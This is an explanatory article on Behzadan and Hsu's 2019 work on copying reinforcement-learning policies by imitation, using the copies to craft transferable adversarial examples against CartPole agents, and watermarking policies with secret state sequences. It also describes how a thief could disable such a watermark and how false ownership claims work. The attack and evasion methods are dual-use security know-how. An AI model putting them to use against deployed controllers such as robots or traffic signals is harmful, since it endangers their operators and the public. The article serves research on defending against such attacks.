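# Vahid Behzadan on stealing reinforcement learning policies by imitation, and on watermarking them

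## What does it mean to steal a trained policy, and what did Behzadan study?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, stored as a file of numbers called weights. The file can take days of computing to produce but only seconds to copy. Someone without access to the file may still learn a lot about the policy by watching the agent act.

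In June 2019, Vahid Behzadan and William Hsu, computer scientists at Kansas State University, posted two short papers on policy theft. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, they train a copy of a policy from recordings of an agent's behaviour, then use the copy to attack the original. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, they train a policy to respond in a fixed way to a secret sequence of states, so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. The experiments in both papers use CartPole, a toy problem.

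### CartPole and the basic terms

In CartPole, a simulated cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the situation consisting of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of the pole's tip. The agent must then push the cart left or right, and it earns a reward of +1 for every step.

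One run from start to finish is an episode. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when the agent reaches the limit of 500 steps. The score is therefore just the number of steps survived, and 500 is the maximum. (The environment's nominal range for the state is wider than the range of play, up to 4.8 units and 24 degrees either way. States beyond even that range never come up in a normal game, and the watermark makes use of them.)

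The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Both 2019 papers set γ at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and a perfect CartPole episode, which scores 500 points, has a discounted total of only about 99 at its start.

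The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now. For an agent that plays as well as possible afterwards, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, write it as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words: the worth of a move is what it pays at once plus the discounted worth of the best move after it. An agent that knew all the correct Q-values would only have to pick the action with the highest one.

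When the pole leans far to the left, a push to the left brings the cart back under it. With good play the episode can then go on for hundreds of steps, which gives that action a Q-value in the nineties. A push to the right tips the pole past 12 degrees and ends the episode after one last point, so its Q-value is 1. When the pole stands nearly straight, the agent can undo a bad push at the next step, and the two Q-values are almost equal. The gap between them is the amount of future reward the agent loses by choosing the worse action. An attacker who can interfere only occasionally would want to know where that gap is large.

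Behzadan and Hsu worked with policies from three training methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action in the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains one output to give each action a probability and another to estimate how good the current state is, then makes actions more likely if they turn out better than that estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO, or PPO2 in the implementation named in the papers) also adjusts action probabilities, but limits how far a single update can move them. Only a DQN produces Q-values for individual actions, so an attacker who wants them for an A2C or PPO2 agent has to estimate them.

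### Copying by example, and fooling a network

In imitation learning, a program acquires a skill from an expert's demonstrations. Each demonstration here is one recorded step: the state, the action the expert took, the state that followed and the reward. The simplest methods train a network to output the action the expert took in each recorded state. More elaborate methods also use the rewards to learn why an action was good. Researchers developed most of these methods with human experts in mind, but Behzadan and Hsu point out that the expert can also be someone else's trained agent, used without its owner's consent.

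Apart from playing CartPole, the copy would be useful mainly for making adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network chooses a different output. Networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. For a policy, the input is the state and the output is an action, so in CartPole an adversarial example would be a state whose four numbers have been shifted slightly to make the policy push right instead of left.

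Behzadan and Munir used two methods to make adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes whether raising or lowering each input number would make the network's answer worse, then shifts each number that way by the same small amount. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) finds the inputs that most influence the output and changes those. Both methods need the network's weights, which an outsider doesn't have.

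Transfer gets around this. An adversarial example transfers when it was made for one network but also changes the output of another. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had used this against image classifiers in 2016. They trained a replica of a network they couldn't see inside, made adversarial examples for the replica and gave them to the original. For this to work, the replica has to be misled by the same small changes as the original, but it doesn't have to be especially good at the task.

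### The 2017 experiments in Pong

Behzadan and Munir, then both at the University of Nevada, Reno, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their target was a DQN that learnt to play the 1970s video game Pong from the screen. Its state was four consecutive frames of 80 by 80 grey pixels, and it could move up, move down or stand still. Training it until it won 51% of its games against a modest computer opponent took about 1.5 million iterations and 16 hours on a rented machine with a graphics card. Two weeks of training brought it above 80%. These figures give some idea of how much training a thief avoids, even for a game as simple as Pong.

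Behzadan and Munir first tested whether adversarial examples exist for such a network. At regular points in training, they drew 100 observations from the DQN's memory of past play and tried to alter each one so that the network would choose a randomly selected wrong action. JSMA succeeded every time. The success rate of FGSM, with a fixed limit on the size of the change, fell by about one percentage point for every further 100,000 observations of training.

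They then trained another Q-network and gave it the same altered screens. More than 70% of the changes affected it too. This is solid evidence that transfer happens between DQNs, but the test conditions favored it. The two networks had similar architectures and trained on the same replay memory, so they differed in little besides their random starting weights and the randomness of training. A real outsider would have access to neither the original network's architecture nor its replay memory.

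Their last experiment is closer to a real attack. The attacker knows the format of the target's inputs, its reward function and roughly how often it updates its network, but has no access to the weights. The attacker can alter pixels but not the score. Behzadan and Munir first trained an adversarial policy whose reward was the negative of the target's. They also trained a replica DQN on the target's observations while the target was still learning. At each step, the adversarial policy selected an action, and the attacker used JSMA to alter the screen until the replica chose that action, then passed the altered screen to the target. The target's reward quickly fell below that of an undisturbed DQN, and it kept losing.

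The 2017 attack already used a replica, but only to help corrupt what an agent still in training learnt (hence "policy induction" in the title). That left open whether someone could copy a finished policy just by watching it play, and whether the copy would be good enough to use in attacking the original. Behzadan and Hsu took up those questions two years later.

### Imitation and direct copying

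Stealing a classifier by observing its outputs was already known as model extraction. Behzadan and Hsu credit Florian Tramèr and colleagues with demonstrating it in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the label it returns for each, and uses these pairs to train a replica. The attack is possible mostly because few services tightly restrict such queries.

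A policy is harder to query. The attacker in the imitation paper passively observes the agent, and so sees the policy's actions only in the states the agent reaches. A good CartPole agent keeps the pole close to upright, so a recording of it will contain thousands of near-vertical poles and hardly any that are about to fall, though the choice of action matters most when the pole is about to fall. An imitator has to guess how to act in the missing states or learn through its own practice.

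The other way to steal a policy is to take the file containing its weights. At the start of the watermark paper, Behzadan and Hsu distinguish "indirect replication" through imitation from "direct policy extraction", and they address the latter. Their terms are a little awkward, since "extraction" for classifiers normally means the indirect kind. It is simpler to use "policy extraction" for every way of obtaining a working copy without permission, "imitation" for training a new network on observed behaviour, and "direct copying" for taking the weights.

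Copying a policy directly gives an exact duplicate, which responds like the original in every state, including states the original has never met in use. An imitated policy is a different network, which may match the original where the recordings were dense but behave quite differently where there were none. A secret response to states that never occur in normal play is therefore copied along with the weights, but an imitator who saw only normal play had no chance to learn it. This makes a watermark of this sort well suited to detecting direct copying.

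Direct copying is also a better starting point than imitation for someone who wants to attack the original policy. If the policy picks its actions without randomness, an adversarial example that works on an exact copy also works on the original. An example that works on an imitated policy may not transfer to the original.

The owner's options also differ between the two kinds of theft. Anyone who can watch a robot or a game-playing agent can record it, so unless the owner hides the agent, they can only make the recordings less useful. The owner can restrict access to the weights, but Behzadan and Hsu argue that protecting them is often impractical or not worthwhile once an adversary has the device that runs the policy. If theft is hard to prevent, being able to recognise a stolen policy afterwards becomes more attractive, and the film and music industries have long used watermarks in that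 way. A thief may also copy the weights and then train them further, which produces a policy that is neither an exact duplicate nor an imitation.

### Where the two papers stand

Between his work on attacks on learning and his work on protecting finished policies, Behzadan wrote a survey with Munir. By October 2018 both were at Kansas State University, where they collected the field's open problems in *The Faults in Our π∗s* (2018). The watermark paper starts from this survey, which Behzadan and Hsu cite for the view that deep reinforcement learning falls short of many of the security requirements of a commercial product. They name protection against theft and unlicensed distribution as one of these requirements.

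The imitation paper appeared online on 3 June 2019 and the watermark paper in the same month. Both appeared at a workshop on AI safety in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019, held alongside IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. CEUR-WS, an open series of workshop proceedings, published the workshop's papers as volume 2419, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019). The bibliographic database dblp lists both under poster papers in *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019), but gives the watermark paper a slightly different title, "Watermarking of DRL Policies with Sequential Triggers".

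Near the end of the imitation paper, Behzadan and Hsu sketch a defence that would add some randomness to the agent's choices, but they set further work on it aside as ["beyond the scope of this dissertation"](). The phrase suggests that the text began as part of Behzadan's doctoral work, which helps explain why they outline the defence without testing it. Behzadan took a doctorate at Kansas State and is now an associate professor at the University of New Haven, where, according to the university's profile *Vahid Behzadan*, he directs a research group on secure and assured learning systems.

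In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the state, the action, the reward or the model itself. The attacks of 2017 and 2019 would both count as state attacks, since in each the attacker alters only what the agent observes.

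## How can an attacker copy a policy by watching it, and what is the copy good for?

The attacker in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* wants to reduce a target's total reward while altering as few of its observations as possible. Behzadan and Hsu assume that the attacker doesn't know the target policy's weights but can see which action the target takes in each state and what reward follows. The attacker can also practise in a replica of the environment, such as a copy of the simulator the owner used for training. During the attack, the attacker can change the state the target observes, but not the reward it receives.

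The most generous of these assumptions is that the attacker has a replica of the environment. Anyone can download CartPole, but a company that makes warehouse robots has little reason to publish its simulator.

### Turning recordings into Q-values

The attacker needs to know which actions would hurt the target, and a network that only repeats the target's choices doesn't provide that. So Behzadan and Hsu use Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which gives every action a Q-value. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for systems such as data centres and autonomous vehicles, where operators often have records of an earlier controller but no accurate simulator.

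DQfD starts with pre-training, in which the network learns only from the demonstrations. After that it acts in the environment and learns from a mixture of the demonstrations and its own experience. Training consists of reducing a loss, a number that measures the network's error. The loss has four parts, and the λs set their relative weight:

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ J_n(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q)

- J_DQ compares the network's Q-value for the recorded action with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action, and squares the difference.
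- J_n does the same over ten steps. It adds up ten recorded rewards before falling back on an estimate, so the effect of a later reward reaches earlier states sooner.
- J_E, the large-margin loss, pushes the Q-value of the expert's action above the Q-values of the others.
- J_L2 penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising a small set of demonstrations.

The large-margin loss for a state s is

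J_E(Q) = max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's recorded action, and the maximum is over all actions a. The margin l is zero when a = a_E and positive otherwise. Behzadan and Hsu set the positive value to 0.8.

Suppose the target pushed left in some state, and the network gives left a Q-value of 40 and right 40.5. Adding the margin of 0.8 raises right to 41.3, so the loss is 41.3 − 40 = 1.3. Training raises the value of left and lowers that of right. The loss is zero only when the recorded action leads by at least 0.8. For example, if left is 41 and right is 40, right with the margin is 40.8, so the maximum is left's 41 and the loss is zero.

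Without this margin term, pre-training goes wrong because the recordings contain no outcomes for actions the expert didn't take, and the Q-values of those actions start out arbitrary. If one of those values is high, the other losses use it as the value of the best next move, which spreads the error to earlier states. The margin keeps the Q-values of untried actions below that of the recorded action.

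But 0.8 is arbitrary and unrelated to how much reward a wrong push would lose. In CartPole the true gap runs from almost nothing to more than 90. An attacker who had only the recordings would learn what the target does, but very little about when a mistake would lose a lot of reward. The attacker has to learn most of that by practicing in the replica.

Behzadan and Hsu recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps from each of three target policies (DQN, A2C and PPO2), which is ten, five or two episodes if the target played perfectly. They then trained a DQfD agent on each set and showed its first 100,000 training steps, which they say are too few for it to converge to an optimal CartPole policy. They tested whether the copies were useful to an attacker, but didn't report how often a copy chose the same action as its target, so the experiments don't show how faithful the copies were.

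### Forcing the worst action

They borrowed the method for their first attack from a companion paper. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) wanted to measure a policy's resilience, meaning the smallest number of altered states (perturbations) that would reduce its reward the most. They trained a second agent, also a DQN, to attack the policy. At each step, this agent either leaves the state alone or perturbs it so that the target takes the action with the lowest Q-value.

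The attacking agent receives a reward of 0 for leaving a state alone and −1 for each perturbation. When the episode ends, it also receives 500 minus the target's score. If the target falls after 9 steps, 7 of them perturbed, the attacking agent's total is −7 + (500 − 9) = 484. Each additional perturbation lowers the total by 1, as does each additional step the target survives, so maximizing the total, ignoring discounting, means minimizing the number of perturbations plus the number of steps.

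In the benchmark, the attacking agent used the target's own Q-values. For A2C and PPO2, Behzadan and Hsu had to calculate these from each agent's estimates of how good a state is. In the imitation paper, they used the Q-values that DQfD had learnt instead. The table gives each paper's average regret per episode, with the average number of perturbations in brackets.

| Target | 5,000 demonstrations | 2,500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | Target's own values |
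|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 490.73 (7.12) | 488.12 (8.09) | 486.37 (10.55) | 491.15 (6.95) |
| A2C | 490.88 (8.48) | 487.64 (8.73) | 487.21 (6.23) | 488.16 (8.71) |
| PPO2 | 490.23 (8.73) | 487.23 (7.76) | 477.61 (7.31) | 490.47 (7.72) |

A regret of 490.73 out of 500 means the DQN lasted about 9 steps, and the attacker perturbed about 7 of them. Even under the weakest attack, on PPO2 with 1,000 demonstrations, the target lasted only about 22 steps.

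Behzadan and Hsu conclude that attacks become less efficient with fewer observations. The regret results support this, since regret falls with fewer demonstrations for all three targets. But the number of perturbations rises steadily only for DQN, and the attack on A2C with 1,000 demonstrations used the fewest of all. The attack on A2C with 5,000 demonstrations also did better on both measures than the attack that used A2C's own values. Perhaps those values were poor, or perhaps differences of this size are due to chance in a single training run.

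The bigger problem is that the experiment assumes every perturbation succeeds. Whenever the attacking agent selects a wrong push, the push happens, and nobody has to find an altered state that would produce it. That assumption is reasonable in a benchmark, where Behzadan and Hsu deliberately measure the worst case, but it leaves out most of the difficulty of an attack.

It also makes the imitated Q-values nearly redundant. In the standard CartPole simulation, the pole falls after about nine steps if every push is in the same direction. An attacker who could force any action might do about as well as the best results in the table by forcing "right" every time, without any demonstrations. CartPole also has only two actions, so the worst one is normally whichever the target didn't choose, and in the benchmark the attacking agent's input already includes the target's choice.

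The procedure is also ambiguous. Behzadan and Hsu replace the target's Q-values with imitated ones but keep the target policy itself among the inputs to the attacking agent's training. Taken literally, this means the attacking agent trains against the real target, which requires much more than passively watching it.

The benchmarking paper contains a harder test that limits the attacking agent to five perturbations per episode. The agent could no longer tip every pole immediately. Regret stayed high for DQN, at 462.5, but reached only 224 for A2C and 268.2 for PPO2. Timing matters more under this limit, so this would have been a better test of the imitated policies, but Behzadan and Hsu did not repeat it with imitated Q-values.

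### Adversarial examples made on the copy

Their other attack drops the assumption that perturbations always work. The attacker makes adversarial examples for the imitated policy, then gives the same altered states to the target policy and checks whether the target's action changes.

Behzadan and Hsu made the examples with FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The change it makes to an input x is

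η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error of a network with weights θ when the right answer is y. A policy's states don't come with right answers, so attackers usually use the action the policy already prefers as y. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives how fast the error grows as each input number increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate. If the signs for a CartPole state were plus, minus, plus and minus, an ε of 0.01 would turn the state (0.10, 0.20, 0.03, −0.10) into (0.11, 0.19, 0.04, −0.11).

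Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can fool a network. Networks behave roughly linearly, so the effects of the individual changes add up. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the average weight has size m, the output can move by εmn. The Pong network that Behzadan and Munir attacked in 2017 had 25,600 inputs, so changes too small to notice could add up to a large one. CartPole has only four inputs, so changes of the same size would add up to much less.

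Behzadan and Hsu used an ε of 0.01, which for the pole's angle is a little over half a degree. With so few inputs, a change of that size should flip the action mainly in states where the policy scores left and right almost equally. In a well-trained policy, a wrong push tends to do the least harm in those states.

The table gives the average number of successful transfers per 500-step episode over 100 episodes, with the share of steps in brackets.

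| Target | 5,000 demonstrations | 2,500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.11 (35%) | 78.19 (16%) | 3.30 (0.7%) |
| A2C | 156.44 (31%) | 151.47 (30%) | 21.58 (4%) |
| PPO2 | 173.94 (35%) | 112.96 (23%) | 74.71 (15%) |

More demonstrations led to more transfers for every target, with a fiftyfold rise for DQN. This is the paper's best evidence that the recordings themselves contribute something. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the rise to the imitator's training data, which resemble the target's more closely when the imitator has more demonstrations.

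The counts are hard to interpret beyond that, because they combine how often FGSM fooled the imitated policy with how often the same altered state then fooled the target. The 3.30 for DQN could mean that few examples transferred or that FGSM found few to begin with. Behzadan and Hsu also do not report any loss of reward from this attack. If the episodes really lasted 500 steps, either the target never carried out the wrong pushes or they did no harm.

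A comparison with random noise is also missing, and it would be especially informative in CartPole, which has only four inputs. In a linear network that weights all inputs equally, random shifts of size ε typically move the output half as far as FGSM does when there are four inputs, but only 1/160 as far when there are 25,600. Noise alone might therefore have caused some of the 175 changed actions.

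In their October 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues describe only this transfer attack, not the forced actions. They classify Behzadan and Hsu's paper under attacks on the "model space", which they define as altering a model's structure, parameters or weights, but Behzadan and Hsu alter only what the target observes. They also write that the method "iteratively queries the original model", but Behzadan and Hsu specify passive observation and mention iterative queries only when describing attacks on classifiers.

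The survey lists an extraction attack by Chen and colleagues and Stealthy Imitation, an attack by Zhuang and colleagues in which the attacker queries the policy rather than just watching it. The attacker doesn't know what range of inputs the policy normally receives, so they guess a distribution of states, send samples from it to the policy, and train a copy on the outputs. They then use the differences between the copy and the original to improve the guess.

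### Does the attacker need a copy of this particular policy?

Behzadan and Hsu's attacker has a replica of the environment and could train a CartPole agent there without watching the target. The benchmarking paper says the DQN target trained for 100,000 steps in total, and the imitator's training curves cover the same number. A useful control would be an attacker who trains an ordinary DQN in the replica for that long and uses it in both attacks. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the damage came from imitation.

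Demonstrations can greatly reduce training in harder tasks. Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games with human players as the experts, and it beat an advanced DQN in 41 of them over the first million steps. They also mention that Schaal pre-trained agents by another method in 1996 and found only one case in which this helped with Cart-Pole.

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019), published shortly before the imitation paper, comes close to the missing comparison. Its targets were DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games, first trained to withstand random noise so that noise alone couldn't explain the results. One attacker trained an imitator from the target's observed states and actions, with no access to the environment. Another trained its own agent in the environment. Both then made adversarial examples and gave them to the target.

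The imitator's examples did about as much damage in all four games as those of the separately trained agent. So imitation is valuable to an attacker who can't access the environment, but it may add little for one who already has a replica of it, as in Behzadan and Hsu's set-up.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack agents that have learnt to earn reward while staying within safety limits. Their attacker starts from 20 recorded episodes, which total 6,000 steps in four of the five simulated tasks, and practises in a matching environment. It never sees the target's weights or sends it test inputs. At each step, the attacker uses a substitute policy and a learnt model of the environment to search for a small change to the observation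 that should lead towards an unsafe state.

Fan and colleagues then replaced the target's recordings with those of another policy trained for the same task. Across 11 pairs of policies, the median damage with the other policy's recordings was 1.03 times the damage with the target's own. The attacker apparently learnt mostly about the task and needed to know little that was specific to the target. Keeping all recordings of a robot secret therefore gives its owner little protection if recordings of a similar robot are available.

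In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) test an attacker that has no copy of the target policy. The target is a PPO policy that controls the lights at a simulated junction in Cologne, using reports from vehicles about the queues in each lane. The attacker can add up to ten non-existent cars to each lane's queue on one approach road.

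One attacker sees the reports from the whole junction and trains a copy that predicts the controller's choice with 99% accuracy. Another sees only the reports from its own approach road, and its copy is 79% accurate. The average wait is 5.3 seconds without an attack, 16.7 seconds when the attacker uses the more accurate copy, and 15.4 seconds with the less accurate one. An attacker with no copy raises the average wait to 17.5 seconds by reporting the maximum number of extra cars at every step. Reporting extra cars at random raises it to 9.8 seconds.

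The reason is much the same as in CartPole. This attacker can only exaggerate a queue, so it knows which way to change the reports without a copy. Saleh and colleagues do find some use for one, since the attacker with the poor copy altered 77% of the reports instead of all of them, and could choose between delaying everyone and getting more green time for its own road.

### Transfer in larger tasks

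CartPole has only four inputs, so it is a weak test of transfer, and results on policies that act from images are more informative. *SEBA* (2025) is an attack on image-based agents in Atari games and in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The attacker can observe states, actions and rewards but not the weights.

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) studied simulated robot arms trained by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded actions without using rewards. They compared five algorithms on three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a rod. For each policy, they computed one small change to the camera images that would work in every state, then applied it to the other policies.

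In the can task, a change computed on a diffusion policy (which builds its action by removing noise in steps) cut the success of a basic behaviour-cloning policy to 1%, while random noise of the same size left it at 72%. Transfer in the other direction was less consistent. A change computed on the basic policy cut the diffusion policy's success to 31% in the can task, compared with 99% under random noise, but only to 93% in the nut task, compared with 96%. All five algorithms use the same type of image-processing network, which probably helps the changes transfer.

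Kalra and colleagues also tested random noise, a comparison missing from Behzadan and Hsu's table. In the cube task, the strongest transferred attack cut one policy's success from 95% to 11%, but random noise alone cut it to 41%. Most of the drop therefore came from the policy's general fragility, which Kalra and colleagues could see only because they had measured the effect of noise.

Fan and colleagues also tried their attack on a physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle driving around an indoor track. They altered the data that its policy received from the camera and motion sensors. When they used a substitute policy trained from recordings, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It never left the track in 5 runs with random changes of the same size or in 20 runs with no attack.

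They also ran the attack with the target's own network in place of the substitute, and the robot left the track in all 5 runs. Using the target's network made a much larger difference for a simpler attack that only tries to change the robot's action as much as possible. With that attack, the robot left the track in 4 of 10 runs with the substitute and in all 5 runs with the target's network.

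## How does a sequential-trigger watermark work, and does it prove ownership?

A direct copy of a policy keeps the policy's responses even to states that never come up in normal play. Behzadan and Hsu use this by training the policy on a second, artificial task, which gives it a secret response to such states.

### One network, two environments

The owner designs a watermark environment that is much smaller than the main environment, which is the task the policy will perform. Both offer the same actions, and their states contain the same number of values, so a single network can handle both. But they have no states in common.

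In each state of the watermark environment, exactly one action leads to the next state. This step, which Behzadan and Hsu call a link, earns a fixed reward c. Any other action earns −c and, in their experiment, ends the episode. The last link leads back to the first state, forming a deterministic loop. A policy that has learnt every right action can go round the loop until it reaches the step limit, which is the same as in the main environment.

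During training, the agent alternates between the two environments. They share no states, so the agent never has to learn two different actions for the same state, and one policy can in principle be optimal in both. But both tasks use the same weights, so learning one could interfere with the other.

The owner also has to decide how complicated to make the loop. A more complicated loop is harder to follow by accident but takes longer to learn.

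### The CartPole watermark

Behzadan and Hsu used four states for CartPole, all with zero velocity.

| State | Cart position | Pole angle | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −25° | 1 (push right) |
| 2 | −5 | +25° | 0 (push left) |
| 3 | +5 | −25° | 1 (push right) |
| 4 | +5 | +25° | 0 (push left) |

These positions and angles lie just outside CartPole's nominal range. The correct action earns +1 and leads to the next state, with state 4 leading back to state 1. An incorrect action earns −1 and ends the episode. A negative angle means the pole leans left, so the watermark always requires a push away from the lean, the opposite of what normally keeps the pole up.

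The agent played one watermark episode after every ten episodes of CartPole. It learnt both tasks, though Behzadan and Hsu report that learning both took more training than learning CartPole alone. Their graph of the joint training runs to about 300,000 steps, but their list of settings gives 100,000. They then tested the watermarked policy and three unwatermarked ones, averaging each score over 100 episodes.

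| Policy | CartPole | Watermark environment |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with watermark | 500 | 500 |
| DQN | 500 | 1.4 |
| A2C | 500 | 2.81 |
| PPO2 | 500 | 2.43 |

The marked policy has a perfect score on both tasks, so the watermark did no visible harm. (A small loss of skill could still be there, since 500 is the maximum and a slightly less steady policy might reach it too.)

The unmarked policies' scores are a little odd. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state either completes the loop and scores 500, or takes at most three correct actions before a wrong one and scores no more than 2. A2C and PPO2 average above 2, so either they chose their actions partly at random or the scoring differed from the description. If the scoring was as described, A2C took nearly four correct actions per episode before its first mistake, while tossing a coin would average one. Unmarked policies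 apparently do better on this test than guesswork, though they still score far below 500.

### Could an unrelated policy pass by accident?

A policy scores 500 by going through the same four states 125 times and choosing the right action at every step. A policy that doesn't randomise repeats its choices on each pass, so the test checks only four choices between two actions, which allows 2⁴ = 16 patterns. If a policy's choices are arbitrary but consistent, it has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the watermark, and running more episodes doesn't change this. An owner who tested 16 unrelated policies of this kind would expect to wrongly identify one as a stolen copy.

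An accidental match quickly becomes less likely as the loop gets longer. With 20 states there are 2²⁰ patterns, so the chance is about one in a million.

The 1 in 16 figure assumes that a policy's responses are independent, and in the CartPole watermark they aren't. The required action depends only on which way the pole leans. If a network responds only to the angle this far outside the normal range, it has four possible patterns of response, one of which is the watermark. But a policy that has learnt to balance a pole might well keep pushing towards the lean, and so fail the watermark test at once. The true rate of accidental matches could therefore be higher or lower than 1 in 16, and finding out requires testing many unmarked policies. Behzadan and Hsu tested three. Even if half of all unmarked policies matched, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that none of those three did.

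Long episodes provide more evidence about policies that randomise. A policy with a 99% chance of being right at each step completes 0.99/0.01 = 99 links on average before its first mistake, so even rare errors bring the score far below 500. Behzadan and Hsu noticed this during training. The agent scored less than 500 in the watermark environment while it explored at a minimum rate of 2%, and reached 500 only once they turned exploration off.

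### Inventing a watermark afterwards

The one-in-a-million figure is also not evidence of ownership if the claimant chose the sequence after seeing the policy's actions. Every policy outputs some action in every state, however strange. A false claimant could feed 20 impossible states to a competitor's policy, record the 20 actions, and design a watermark environment that requires those actions. The competitor's policy would then get a perfect score on a watermark that nobody had trained into it.

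The remedy is to register the sequence in advance. The owner publishes a hash of the sequence somewhere that records the date. Anyone with the sequence can compute this short string, but they can't practically recover the sequence from the string. In a dispute, the owner reveals the sequence and others check it against the hash. Szyller and colleagues proposed registration for classifiers in *DAWN* (2019), which appeared in the same month as the policy watermark. They suggest using a time-stamped public bulletin board, such as a blockchain, and treating whoever published first as the original owner if two parties claim the same model.

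Behzadan and Hsu's procedure doesn't include this registration step. The owner would have to register before anyone else can query the policy, because otherwise a false claimant could record the policy's answers and register them first.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) that registration doesn't stop every false claim. In their attack, a dishonest accuser trains several image classifiers, makes adversarial examples that fool all of them, and registers these as a secret test. When someone else later trains a classifier for the same task, most of the examples fool that one too. With a realistic threshold for deciding ownership, the attack worked against all six published schemes they tried. About 68% of the examples fooled Amazon's commercial face-analysis service.

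The equivalent for CartPole would take no computing. An accuser could register the same four states but require a push in the direction the pole leans, and many honestly trained policies might pass.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge in a dispute should train some independent models and run them on the accuser's test. If all of them pass, the judge rejects the claim. Behzadan and Hsu's test of three unmarked policies is a small version of this check. The check takes little computation in CartPole, but it could take a lot for a policy that took weeks to train. Alternatively, the judge could choose the secret test and give it to the owner before training, but this would require a judge for every policy, including the great majority that nobody ever disputes.

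### Hiding the watermark from a test

The discussion so far assumes that the thief does nothing to avoid detection. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, object that the watermark states are easy to spot because they come from a different environment. A thief who notices them can falsify the policy's answers.

In CartPole, the thief could disable the watermark with a line or two of code in front of the network that pushes at random whenever the position is beyond 4.8 or the angle beyond 24 degrees. This wouldn't affect normal play, which never reaches those states. The thief wouldn't need to know the secret sequence, or even that this policy has a watermark.

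This defeats an owner who can only send states to the thief's system and observe the actions, but not an investigator who obtained the weights and could run the network without the extra code. The scheme is therefore better suited to a court-ordered inspection than to checking products remotely.

No physical cart could follow the watermark's sequence of states. Between states 2 and 3, the cart jumps ten units in a single step, and the pole swings from 25 degrees on one side to 25 degrees on the other. The verifier therefore has to feed the numbers to the policy directly. Wang points out in *Security and Ownership Verification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this watermark and the one Chen and colleagues proposed both require complete control over the states that the suspect agent receives. In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) consider such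 access unrealistic in many cases, because someone checking a robot may have only video of it.

### Altered copies

Chen and colleagues also object that Behzadan and Hsu marked only a DQN and never tested whether the watermark survives changes to the network. A thief might train the copy a little further (fine-tuning) or compress it to run on cheaper hardware.

Behzadan and Hsu anticipated altered copies. They propose using the suspect policy's average reward in the watermark environment as a measure of how likely it is that the policy came from the original. But they give no threshold, and a small change to the copy can make its score drop sharply. If fine-tuning changes the copy's action in just one of the four states, and the copy doesn't randomise, its score falls from 500 to 2 or less, which is below the unmarked A2C policy's score.

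Testing each state separately and counting the right answers would be better. With 20 independent states, a policy with arbitrary answers would get 18 or more right only about one time in 5,000, so the owner could allow two changed answers and still have strong evidence. Four states are too few for this, because such a policy would get at least three right 5 times in 16.

There is some reason to expect the watermark to survive light fine-tuning. In each watermark state, a fully trained DQN should give the right action a Q-value near 100 and the wrong one a value of −1, and small changes to the weights may not reverse such a large gap. But if the network's choice of action in a watermark state did change, training on CartPole alone would never correct it, and nobody has reported how much training it would take to cause such a change.

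More recent work reports error rates. In *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% and used 16 recorded runs per test. They detected their watermark every time in all four combinations of model and robot they tried. They warn that fine-tuning can weaken a policy's response to a rare trigger, and that an owner would need a separate trigger for each customer's copy to tell the copies apart.

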